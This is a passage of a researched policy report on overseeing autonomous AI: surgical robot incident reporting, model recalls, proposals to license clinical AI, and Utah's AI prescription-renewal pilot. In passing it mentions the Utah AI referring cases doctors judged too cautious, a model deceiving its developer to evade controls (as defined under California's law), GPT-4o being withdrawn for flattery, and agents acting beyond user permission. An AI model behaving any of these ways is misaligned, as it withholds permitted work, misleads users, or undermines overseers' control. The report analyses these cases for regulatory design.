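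Alemzadeh and colleagues calculated a fairly constant rate of 83.4 reported injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations from 2007 onwards, using the maker's figures for the number of operations. But total reports rose from about 550 per 100,000 operations in 2004–2011 to about 1,000 in 2013. Changes in reporting probably explain at least part of this rise. The maker changed how it reported broken instrument cables in 2012, and the FDA and the press drew attention to robotic surgery in early 2013.

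### Why a count is not a rate

To calculate how often a robot injures patients, a regulator needs the number of injuries and the number of operations. MAUDE contains an unknown fraction of the injuries and no count of operations. The FDA adds that entries may be duplicates or contain unverified information, and that a report doesn't prove the device was at fault.

Two imaginary robots show how misleading the count can be:

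| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Injury reports | 40 | 40 |
| Operations | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Reported injuries per 100,000 operations | 40 | 200 |
| Share of injuries that anyone reports | 10% | 80% |
| Actual injuries | 400 | 50 |
| Actual injuries per 100,000 operations | 400 | 250 |

Robots A and B have the same number of injury reports, but B has performed a fifth as many operations, so its reported injury rate is five times higher. A is the more dangerous robot, but its hospitals report few of their injuries, while B's report most of theirs. A regulator that restricted B because of its higher reported rate would be penalizing its hospitals for honest reporting.

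The historical data allow a rough estimate of how much goes unreported. The 8,061 malfunction reports amount to 0.46% of about 1.745 million operations, while hospitals that published their own records found malfunctions in 3% of operations on average. If the hospitals' rate applied nationally, there would have been about 52,000 malfunctions, of which MAUDE contains roughly 15%. Given the uncertainty in the hospitals' average, that share could be between 11% and 24%. Some of the unreported malfunctions were probably too minor for the maker to have to report.

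Many clinicians never report the device problems they see. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined surveys from several thousand health professionals. About 45% had encountered a harmful event involving a device, but only 17% had ever reported one. The surveys varied widely, so these averages are rough.

Newer studies of robots have the same limitations. In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found 521 MAUDE reports on hip replacement from 2017 to 2021, describing 546 events. More than half of the events were hardware failures during the operation, but that proportion does not measure how often the hardware fails.

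*Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (2026) found 140 reports on robots for joint replacement, only three of them submitted by health services. The number of reports tripled from 16 in 2024 to 48 in 2025. The researchers had national figures on robotic bone and joint operations for only two financial years, and the total grew by 34% from the first to the second, from 20,876 to 28,008. If the number of operations grew by another third in 2025, the number of reports per operation more than doubled, but if operations tripled, it didn't change.

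### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Recalls are a more reliable sign of trouble than individual reports, because the maker has usually concluded that something needs fixing. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), and half of those recalls came within 458 days of authorization.

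Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. The difference remained large after Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics. Hardware may have more ways to fail, or its failures may be easier to see. An AI-controlled surgical robot would belong to the group with the higher recall rate.

The evidence that clinical testing prevents recalls is weaker. Makers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment, the clearest remaining association was for devices with missing information about such studies, whose estimated recall rate was 1.39 times that of tested devices. The 95% credible interval was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no real difference.

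For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues found no problem report in MAUDE and no safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched. The makers may have discovered those faults through their own tests or through complaints that never became public. Either way, someone watching only the public databases would have had no warning of about half of the recalls.

### Robots in cancer surgery

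Some harms would not lead to a device report even if every hospital followed the rules. The studies that supported the FDA's clearances followed patients for 30 days. If a cancer returned three years after a robotic operation, neither the surgeon nor the patient would have much reason to suspect the robot.

A randomized trial called LACC revealed a possible problem with operating on cervical cancer through small incisions. Before its results came out in 2018, surgeons performed nearly three-quarters of radical hysterectomies for this cancer that way, according to Houston Methodist's *Pivotal cervical cancer study finds open surgery superior to minimally invasive techniques*. This operation removes the womb and the tissue around it. The trial assigned 631 women at 33 centres to open surgery or to surgery through small incisions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 96.5% of women were alive and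 free of cancer after four and a half years with open surgery, compared with 86.0% with small incisions. In the final analysis, overall survival was 96.2% with open surgery and 90.6% with small incisions.

Only 15.6% of the women in the small-incision group, or about 50, had robotic surgery, and the others had conventional keyhole surgery. Results were similar for both techniques, but 50 patients are too few to say much about the robot. Nobody has established why small incisions led to worse results.

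In February 2019, the FDA warned patients and doctors that the safety and effectiveness of robots for mastectomy and other cancer surgery had not been established (FDA, 2019). It had learned from published research that surgeons were using robots for unauthorized purposes and that some patients had poor outcomes. It had also received a few injury reports, but the evidence on survival came from studies comparing groups of patients.

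The FDA repeated its warning about breast cancer in August 2021, after allegations that researchers were studying robotic mastectomy without the required FDA oversight. Craven (2021) reports in *FDA updates safety communication for robotically assisted surgical devices used in mastectomy* that Medscape journalists had found studies that didn't measure cancer outcomes or didn't treat them as a main result. Intuitive replied that its own ongoing trial had FDA approval.

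Shapiro and Mullen object that the warnings intruded on the practice of medicine. Federal law protects a doctor's freedom to use a legally marketed device for any condition, and the 2021 warning mentioned no patients injured by a robot. The 2019 warning had cited only "limited, preliminary evidence" of worse survival. They argue that by this standard, the FDA should be warning about all sorts of devices. They also think that demanding long-term cancer data discourages makers from seeking permission for cancer surgery.

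The warnings didn't forbid anything, though. They told patients what was unknown and suggested questions to ask their surgeon. A warning can still make hospitals more cautious and help a patient who sues. After the first warning, Intuitive said surgeons were confused about its scope. But the LACC trial had shown that the way a surgeon reaches a tumour can affect survival, even when the surgeon is skilled. That result made it reasonable to ask for evidence about breast cancer, although it didn't show that robotic mastectomy was dangerous.

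The FDA removed both warnings in 2024 without explanation, according to the petition against the da Vinci SP robot published by Northeastern University School of Law. The trial supporting the robot's 2025 clearance for mastectomy had data on 26 patients who had robotic surgery and 27 who had open surgery. Innolitics' copy of the clearance file shows serious complications in one robotic-surgery patient and six open-surgery patients, which is an encouraging sign for recovery from the operation.

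The American Society of Breast Surgeons (2026) reports that the trial ended before reaching its planned size because the FDA had cleared the robot. Researchers will still follow the participants for five years, but if the final groups aren't much larger than 26 patients, the results will show little about whether the robot affects cancer recurrence. If, for example, cancer normally returned in 5% of patients within five years, a group of 26 would have one or two recurrences. A robot that doubled the risk would add about one more, which could easily happen by chance.

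Mayo Clinic now offers the operation in Minnesota and Florida. In March, Northeastern University School of Law (2026) published a further petition for the FDA to require monitoring of cancer outcomes and completion of the trial at its original size. If the FDA had attached such conditions to the clearance, patients could have had access to the robot while researchers continued to collect the missing evidence.

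Data from ordinary care can sometimes fill such a gap. Intuitive used insurance claims to study survival after prostate removal, and the FDA then allowed a change to the precaution on two da Vinci models. The revised text lists overall survival as part of the evidence for prostate removal. It does not list recurrence, or survival after any other cancer operation. Claims data cover many more patients than a trial, but the patients are not randomly assigned, so researchers have to adjust for differences between the groups.

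Years after surgical robots came into common use, two randomized trials are still comparing robotic with open surgery for cervical cancer. *Advances in Screening, Immunotherapy, Targeted Agents, and Precision Surgery in Cervical Cancer* describes one of them, RACC, whose mature results are pending, and notes that guidelines continue to favour open surgery. *ROCC/GOG-3043* describes the other.

### Incident reporting laws for AI

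Europe, California and New York have adopted laws that require some AI companies to report serious incidents:

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure | Most high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
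| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's developer | Serious incidents and possible corrections | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under a voluntary code) | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents similar to California's | 72 hours | Starts in January 2027 |

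An AI-controlled surgical robot in Europe will mostly stay under the medical device rules. Its maker will have to file a separate report under the AI Act only for a breach of fundamental rights.

California's four kinds of incident are theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it does not cover agents built on smaller models, no matter how many people use them.

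These definitions exclude most of the likely failures of an ordinary agent. If an AI travel agent booked a non-refundable $900 flight to the wrong city, its developer would probably not have to report it under any of the four sets of rules. Even if the same fault affected 10,000 users, the $9 million in losses would be far below California's threshold, and a travel assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk in Europe.

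The larger difference from device law is in the reporting of near misses. A robot's maker must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it could cause serious harm if it happened again. About three-quarters of the reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues found were of this kind. The AI laws mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. California's rule on deception is the closest to a malfunction-reporting requirement because it doesn't require an injury.

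A similar rule for agents might cover any action beyond the user's permission that could have caused serious loss, including a payment that the bank blocked. Developers might receive very many such cases, so they could send regulators quarterly totals for the common ones, as device makers can, and individual reports for new or severe ones.

### Who would notice an agent's mistake

Software errors are easier to miss than a broken robotic instrument, which several people in the operating room can see. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation from software may never learn that the software was at fault. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 215 reports under product codes for stand-alone medical software from 2015 to 2019, compared with 5.1 million for all devices. The comparison is crude because there were far fewer stand-alone software products and other codes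 cover some software.

The user of an AI agent is often in the same position. A user who finds the wrong flight in their calendar will complain, but one whose agent regularly pays 5% more than necessary probably won't. A stranger whose personal details the agent has sent to the wrong company may not know that an agent was involved. Each case of such harm looks like ordinary bad luck, as does a cancer that returns years later. A developer could detect the overpayment by comparing the agent's purchases with those of people doing the same task.

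Unlike the FDA, developers of hosted agents can count how often people use their product. Suppose an agent makes two million purchases in a month and users complain about 30 unauthorized ones, a rate of 1.5 per 100,000. The developer then checks 10,000 purchases at random and finds five unauthorized ones, a rate of 50 per 100,000. At that rate, the agent made about 1,000 unauthorized purchases in the month (95% confidence interval roughly 320 to 2,300), and users reported only about 3% of them.

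These random checks are a form of active surveillance, which means looking for harm instead of waiting for reports. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) quotes an editorial calling for the same approach to medical devices, using data from routine care. The law could require developers of AI agents to report the results of such checks and the number of tasks performed, along with individual incidents. Otherwise a regulator would have the same trouble interpreting the reports as a reader of MAUDE.

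No single company holds all the necessary records. The developer has the conversation and the agent's commands, the airline has the booking, and the bank knows whether the payment went through. If one company supplies the model and another builds the agent, each may have only part of the log. The EU AI Act will require providers and professional users of high-risk systems to keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. That would often be long enough to investigate a wrong booking, but not harm that emerges after a year. Keeping everything for longer would put private data at risk, since agents' logs can contain emails, medical details and passwords.

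An investigator also needs to know which version of the model was running. Dots can use different models for different tasks, so the date alone might not identify it. A useful incident report would therefore include the model version, the instructions, the tools and the permissions in force at the time.

### Recalling a model

A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every user within hours. OpenAI did so in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after release because the model had become too flattering. A maker of surgical robots would need much longer to find and replace every defective instrument.

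Switching off a faulty model doesn't necessarily end the harm, because an agent running on it may have scheduled payments, given another service access to its user's files or written programs that are still running. A thorough recall would identify the affected tasks, cancel any actions still pending and tell users what they need to check. The developer would also have to avoid stopping agents at a dangerous moment. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's records, for example, might leave some in the old system and some in the new one, so letting it finish under supervision or restoring a backup might be safer.

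Someone must also have the authority to order a recall. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. California's law relies on financial penalties and gives regulators no comparable power, so a regulator could learn of a dangerous model from an incident report and still depend on the developer to withdraw it.

Downloadable weights are much harder to recall. Weights are the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without its developer. The developer can take down the original file, publish a corrected version and ask hosting sites to remove copies. But it can't delete or correct copies on private computers, and it may not know who has them. Other people may have retrained the model and released versions under new names that still have the fault.

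The closest equivalent in device law is a warning to users, which works only for people who see it and want to comply. Someone using the model for fraud would ignore it. Cloud companies could refuse to run the faulty version, which would affect many businesses but not people who run it on their own hardware.

Downloadable weights make investigation easier because outside researchers can test the exact version involved in an incident. The developer of a hosted model might change or retire it before anyone else has examined it, though a rule requiring developers to preserve withdrawn versions for investigators would remove most of that difference. But developers can't withdraw weights that have been downloaded, and being able to study a fault doesn't make up for that. The FDA has asked whether closer monitoring of generative AI devices after sale could replace some of the evidence that makers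 must provide beforehand. That makes some sense for a hosted model, because its developer can act on what the monitoring finds. For downloadable weights, the developer would need most of the evidence before release.

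## Licences for clinical AI that acts without a clinician

Clinical AI falls between a surgical robot and a general AI agent. It affects patients, as a surgical robot does, so regulators, professional boards and malpractice courts already have rules that might apply to it. But it often runs on a language model, as a general agent does, and that model can respond to almost any request. Some companies want it to act without a clinician approving each step, and Utah has begun a trial of one such system.

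Some researchers think governments should license these systems much as they license doctors. Yang and colleagues suggested an early version, in which the FDA would certify a surgical robot's design and the medical profession would license the robot as a surgeon. They had in mind Level 5 of their scale, and possibly Level 4, but did not explain what the robot would have to do to earn a licence or who could revoke it. Newer proposals, mostly about language models, are more detailed.

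### Examination, residency and licence

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) argues that generative AI strains the FDA's rules for medical software. The agency has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools under those rules, mostly for narrow tasks, but a product built on a language model might interpret a blood test, suggest a dose and counsel the patient. Different companies may have trained the model, adapted it for medicine and supplied a plug-in, with no clear rule about which of them is responsible for a mistake.

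Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, summarizes a proposal for licensing clinical AI in stages modelled on a doctor's career. The AI first takes an examination on a defined list of skills. It then does a "residency", a supervised pilot at a health system nationally accredited for such work. If it does well, it receives a licence that specifies which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital's AI committee decides which of those functions to allow locally, as hospitals do when they grant a surgeon privileges, and can switch the system off if its results are poor.

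Every year, the developer would rerun an updated set of tests and report on the AI's clinical performance. A licensing board would investigate complaints and could demand a correction, put the system on probation, or suspend or revoke its licence. It would keep a public database of these actions. Bressman and colleagues would prefer a new federal board. Existing bodies could also share the work, with the FDA assessing each system before release and state medical boards handling discipline, so that developers would not have to apply to 50 states.

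The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for an AI with a restricted licence or a higher-risk function. The developer would become liable as the AI gained autonomy in lower-risk work. This arrangement is fairer than blaming a clinician who never saw the case, but it gives developers a financial reason to keep a clinician nominally in charge.

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel endorsed licensing in *JAMA* in April 2026, focusing particularly on systems that set their own goals, plan the steps and carry them out unsupervised. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman describes how licensing would work in a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI would first need to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialty examination. It would then treat a set number of patients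 in the clinic while human clinicians reviewed the cases.

If the AI performed adequately, it would get a licence for a defined range of work in that setting. For example, it might interview patients and suggest what to do next, but a clinician would have to approve any prescription. The licence would last one or two years, and the AI would hand over any case that was serious or outside its range. Bergman wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees. The office's certificates would bind the states, but states would still set rules on supervision, enforcement and insurance coverage.

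Bergman argues that AI could make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors only if it handles some cases alone, rather than just helping existing doctors. But the clinics that need such AI most may also have the fewest people to supervise its residency, so the reviewers might have to work remotely.

The residency would probably reveal more than the examination, but how much more would depend on the number of patients, which Bergman doesn't specify. Even 1,000 patients with no serious errors would be compatible with an error rate of up to 0.3%. Health systems would also have to check the AI on their own patients. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system, to show that good results reported by the seller may not carry over to another hospital.

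### The FDA's competency assessment

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI borrows from the way the medical profession assesses clinicians, though it does not propose licences. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes the paper's proposed risk grid, which combines a product's independence with the severity of harm. Independence could range from producing a health risk score to prescribing medication.

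A product's position can change during a conversation, as when a chatbot begins by explaining the causes of chest pain and ends by telling the user to stay at home. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA is also considering whether products for patients are riskier than those for professionals, since patients are less able to recognize a bad answer. A tool that decides who needs urgent care can do harm by missing an emergency or by sending too many people to hospital.

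The assessment would have two parts. In the first, called benchmarking, the maker would test the AI's clinical knowledge, reasoning, communication and safety behaviour. If the AI can act on its own, the tests would include planning and carrying out tasks with several steps. In the second part, clinical confirmation, the maker would check those results against real care. Depending on the risk, the maker might run the AI on old patient records, have clinicians judge its answers or conduct a clinical study. The FDA asks whether independent organizations could run some of the tests and look after the test data.

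Another option is shadow deployment, in which the AI runs alongside normal care without affecting it. For prescription renewals, the AI would process each real request while a doctor decided it as usual, and researchers would compare the two decisions. The AI's mistakes would not change any patient's prescription. Researchers would learn less about a chatbot that interviews patients, because the patients would be answering the doctor's questions instead of the chatbot's.

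The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty at authorization if the maker monitored the product more closely afterwards. Some uncertainty will remain because nobody can test every question a patient might type. The maker could rerun the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of cases and watch for a decline in performance.

This exchange makes the most sense for errors that appear quickly and do little harm. If an AI kept renewing a drug that was slowly damaging a diabetic patient's kidneys, everyone might mistake the damage for a complication of the diabetes, and monitoring could miss it for years. For such a product, the FDA would need more of the evidence in advance.

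The competency assessment is still an idea. According to MedTech Dive, no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Lenz notes that some of the FDA's 26 questions are about agentic AI. The agency asks whether such systems need extra evaluation because people have fewer chances to review what they do.

### How Utah's prescription pilot works

Utah has gone ahead without a federal framework. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend particular rules for companies that want to test AI. In October 2025 the office signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service. Doctronic's AI began handling prescription renewals in January 2026.

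In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state promises not to penalize Doctronic for unlicensed practice or discipline a doctor who appears as the prescriber but has no contact with the patient. The AI itself does not receive a licence. The office and Doctronic can each end the agreement at any time.

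To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working. If everything is in order, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. It has to refer complex or contradictory cases to a doctor, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

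Doctors check less of the AI's work as the number of patients grows:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

This is a simple form of graduated autonomy, since the task stays the same while supervision decreases. The FDA has no comparable arrangement for surgical robots.

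These patient numbers are small, though, for a list that originally had 192 drugs. If each of the first 250 patients renewed one drug, that would average 1.3 patients per drug. An uncommon drug could reach Phase 3 without a doctor having reviewed any renewals of it. Even if no serious errors occurred in 1,250 patients across all the drugs, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 0.24%.

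The sampling in Phase 3 would also be slow to detect rare errors. Suppose the AI handled 10,000 renewals a month and made a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000. Doctors who reviewed 5% of the renewals at random would find a mistake about once every two months, by which time the AI would have made about 20.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) promises that the AI must demonstrate "consistent safety" in Phase 1 before Phase 2 begins. That lets officials delay Phase 2, but outsiders can't tell whether, for example, 91% agreement would be enough. An FDA change control plan has to set such a threshold before anyone sees the results.

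### The drugs and the missing records

The list includes vitamins, allergy tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives, blood pressure drugs and blood thinners. It leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. Clinical experts removed several riskier drugs before the launch, but some doctors thought others should be removed too. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the state's medical licensing board, points out in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that a blood thinner can become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer.

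In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and adding safeguards for other drugs. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and refer the patient to a doctor if any answer was worrying. The patient would also need to see a doctor after about 90 days and twice a year after that. Doctronic has since dropped a heart rhythm drug from the list. Setting the AI's autonomy drug by drug is more sensible than setting one level for everything from vitamin E to blood thinners.

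The AI doesn't normally see the patient's medical record, which is a harder problem. The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not a recent kidney test or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which could make some antidepressants unsuitable. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the record or arrange a free video visit with a doctor. It instead recommended a weaker rule, that Doctronic must suggest these options and ask patients why if they refuse.

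The office argues that a strict rule would exclude people with no regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. It notes that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without seeing the full record. But it concedes that pharmacists may know the patient, and that the missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. The office says the list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but in the same memorandum it proposes blood tests for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list.

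### Results so far

Utah has published data from the first five months. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. Doctors judged 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% too cautious.

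According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, a second doctor then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The second doctor did not recheck the renewals that the first had accepted, so this procedure could only raise the approval rate. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, State of Utah officials report that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which suggests that many of the disagreements were matters of judgement.

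The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has since started an independent evaluation. The doctors judged each case from information the AI had collected, so if the AI had failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor might also have approved the renewal without knowing about it.

About three months after the pilot launched, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system could exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

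In July 2026, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, and Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October, and it could be extended once, by up to a year. Utah has received about 40 proposals for other healthcare pilots.

### What the critics want

Eric Bressman, the Penn researcher who helped write the 2025 licensing proposal, does not regard Utah's pilot as an example of it. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) accepts that renewing a long-term prescription is less risky than diagnosing a disease, but objects to a process in which companies choose their own benchmarks, persuade a regulator that these are adequate, and study performance after launch. Bressman compares this to American medicine before the Flexner Report of 1910, which exposed the uneven quality of medical schools and led to common standards.

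Doctronic's application supports part of this criticism. Its main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by the company's own scientists. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of them, but diagnosis is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a blood thinner. A shadow deployment on a few thousand real renewal requests would have been more relevant, without anyone having to rely on the AI's decisions. In the state's defence, Phase 1 is not much riskier than a shadow deployment, as long as a doctor checks every renewal properly.

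Another dispute concerns who pays for injuries. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards. But TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for prescribing errors. The contract preserves patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the office proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause and exempt renewals from the cap.

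### The Cicero Institute's model bill

Utah's agreement is temporary and covers one company. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from the Cicero Institute, would let a state license any company offering clinical AI. Cicero is a think tank whose founder, Joe Lonsdale, also co-founded the software company Palantir. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced licensing bills, many adapted from Cicero's model bill.

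Each licence would have a class and an autonomy modifier. Class A is for services that operate under state authority without FDA clearance, Class B is for products that the FDA has authorized, and Class C is for therapy, coaching and monitoring that involve no diagnosis. The modifiers are as follows:

| Modifier | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Work that needs no licence, if the company wants one anyway, for example to bill insurers |
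| L1 | Gives advice on critical or urgent conditions |
| L2 | Acts under a clinician who can intervene |
| L3 | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes with no clinician involved in each case |

Whether a company needs a licence depends on the AI's role and the patient's condition, which resemble the FDA's two measures of risk. All fully autonomous services need L3, whether they offer preventive advice or treat a stroke. The definition of clinical AI includes robotic systems, so a surgical robot with FDA clearance could hold a Class B licence, much as Yang and colleagues imagined.

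The bill would also let a company move from L2 to the more autonomous L3 by submitting safety data showing that its AI performs at least as well as human clinicians. But it doesn't require companies to start at L2. A company could apply for L3 immediately, and the regulator would then have to decide whether to require a period of physician review.

New licences would normally be provisional for two years, during which the regulator could limit the number of patients, the area or the conditions treated. A physician's referral or attestation could exempt patients from some of these limits if they had severe or multiple chronic illnesses or lived in areas short of clinicians. This exemption would most benefit people with the least access to care, but it would also expose some of the sickest patients to the AI when there was the least evidence about it.

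Several provisions favour quick entry. The regulator would have 90 days to decide on a complete application, plus 30 if the trial needed a full ethics review. If it missed the deadline, a company that swore it met the minimum requirements would automatically receive a provisional licence for up to 90 days. A new general restriction on what licensed AI may do would need substantial evidence of a risk to patients and six votes from a nine-member board with only four clinicians. The FDA, by contrast, generally expects the maker to supply the evidence before a device goes on sale.

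Cicero argues that long waits and a shortage of doctors already harm patients, so delaying clinical AI harms them too. It also argues that medical boards may restrict AI to protect doctors' incomes, so the bill would stop those boards from limiting licensed services. This is a reasonable worry about any profession that regulates its own competitors. The automatic licence is harder to defend, because an understaffed regulator would end up admitting systems it had not finished reviewing.

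The bill would give patients some financial protection by requiring companies to carry malpractice insurance (its example is $1 million per incident and $3 million in total) and post a bond of at least $50,000. During the provisional period, it would cap damages for pain and suffering unless the company had been grossly negligent or worse. Companies would also have to consider the number of patients when buying insurance, which matters because $3 million would come to only $60,000 each if one fault injured 50 patients.

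### Whether examinations predict practice

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel would start with the examinations that doctors take. Bressman argues that passing a board-style test is no longer meaningful for a language model. A model may answer the questions very well and still invent facts, agree with a mistaken patient or respond differently when someone rewords a request. Bressman also proposes an examination, but one designed around the ways AI fails.

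Medical examinations were designed for people. A doctor who passes has also spent years with patients and can probably tell when one sounds confused on the phone, an ability no written question tested. A model with the same score may lack it. The median is also a less useful threshold for a model that could treat patients in every clinic at once, because its copies could all make the same mistake, whereas below-average doctors make different ones.

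No model that fails the examination should get a licence, so the examination is still an easy way to reject weak models. Evidence about safe practice has to come mainly from supervised work. The evidence is mixed on whether surgeons' training ratings predict complications, which suggests that licensing boards should check their assessments of supervised work against patients' later outcomes.

### Whether states or the FDA should decide

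Utah and Doctronic regard prescription renewal as the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Bressman argues that the software is a medical device under the FDA's guidance. The FDA's discussion paper uses prescribing as an example, which is consistent with this view, but the paper has no legal force. An FDA spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots, and Doctronic's executives would not tell the newspaper whether they had sought permission.

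The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI prescribe drugs without human sign-off if the state approved. It had not left committee by April 2026. Bressman sees the bill's existence as a sign that the law is unsettled at best. Until Congress or the FDA settles the question, a company could spend years building a record under a state agreement and then learn that it had needed federal permission. Utah's agreement leaves Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs.

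Leaving licensing entirely to the states could also weaken standards. Cicero's bill would generally require a state to recognize another state's full licence unless that state's rules were materially less protective, so companies would have a reason to apply first wherever approval was easiest. A single federal standard would prevent this, but Bergman acknowledges that only Congress can impose one on the states. Bergman also warns that reviewing a model before release, as the White House proposed this year for some powerful models, would not show how it performs in a particular clinic.

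Under one long-term option that Utah has put to its medical board, the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the state's licensing division would handle discipline. This is close to what Yang and colleagues suggested in 2017, and it gives each body work it already knows how to do. The bodies would still need to agree on who acts first when a licensed system starts making mistakes.

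### Whether a doctor should review every decision

The medical board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argues that every refill requires a clinical decision, because the patient may have new side effects, have started another drug or no longer need the one being refilled. Without that assessment, patients could stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. The state refused, saying that doctors were already reviewing every renewal in Phase 1.

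That answer will no longer apply once Phase 2 begins. The state's better argument is that ordinary care often falls short of the board's standard. The state's May memorandum describes clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Requiring only the AI to do a full review would hold it to a higher standard than the doctors it replaces.

Mandatory review could make care worse, because a patient who runs out of tablets while waiting for it may stop taking the medicine. The office cites an estimate that links 125,000 American deaths a year to failure to take medicines as prescribed. That figure includes people who stop because of cost or side effects, so easier renewals could prevent only some of those deaths.

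At the rates reported in Utah, doctors reviewing 1,000 recommended renewals would question about 90, and a second doctor would find about 60 of those acceptable. If the second doctors were right, review would delay two sound renewals for every one that needed a closer look. That is probably worthwhile for a blood thinner, but it may not be for an allergy tablet.

A doctor who agrees with the AI nine times out of ten may also start approving renewals without reading them, as many of Anthropic's testers seem to have done with Claude Code's requests. Doctors would use their attention better by reviewing every renewal of the riskier drugs and a random sample of the others.

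Phase 2 could provide some of the missing evidence, because doctors will review each renewal only after it has gone to the pharmacy. The state could count how often a renewal that a doctor would have blocked harmed the patient. With 1,000 patients, the state would probably detect only the more common harms. A larger trial could randomly assign requests for low-risk drugs to the AI alone or to the AI with a doctor's review, and compare missed doses, side effects and hospital visits.

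## Applying the surgical model to general AI agents

Utah could list the drugs that Doctronic's AI may renew, but nobody could write such a list for a general AI agent. The rules on releasing general models don't require one. They focus on the worst things a model could do, such as breaking into a power company's computers, and leave developers and users to decide which everyday tasks to give it.

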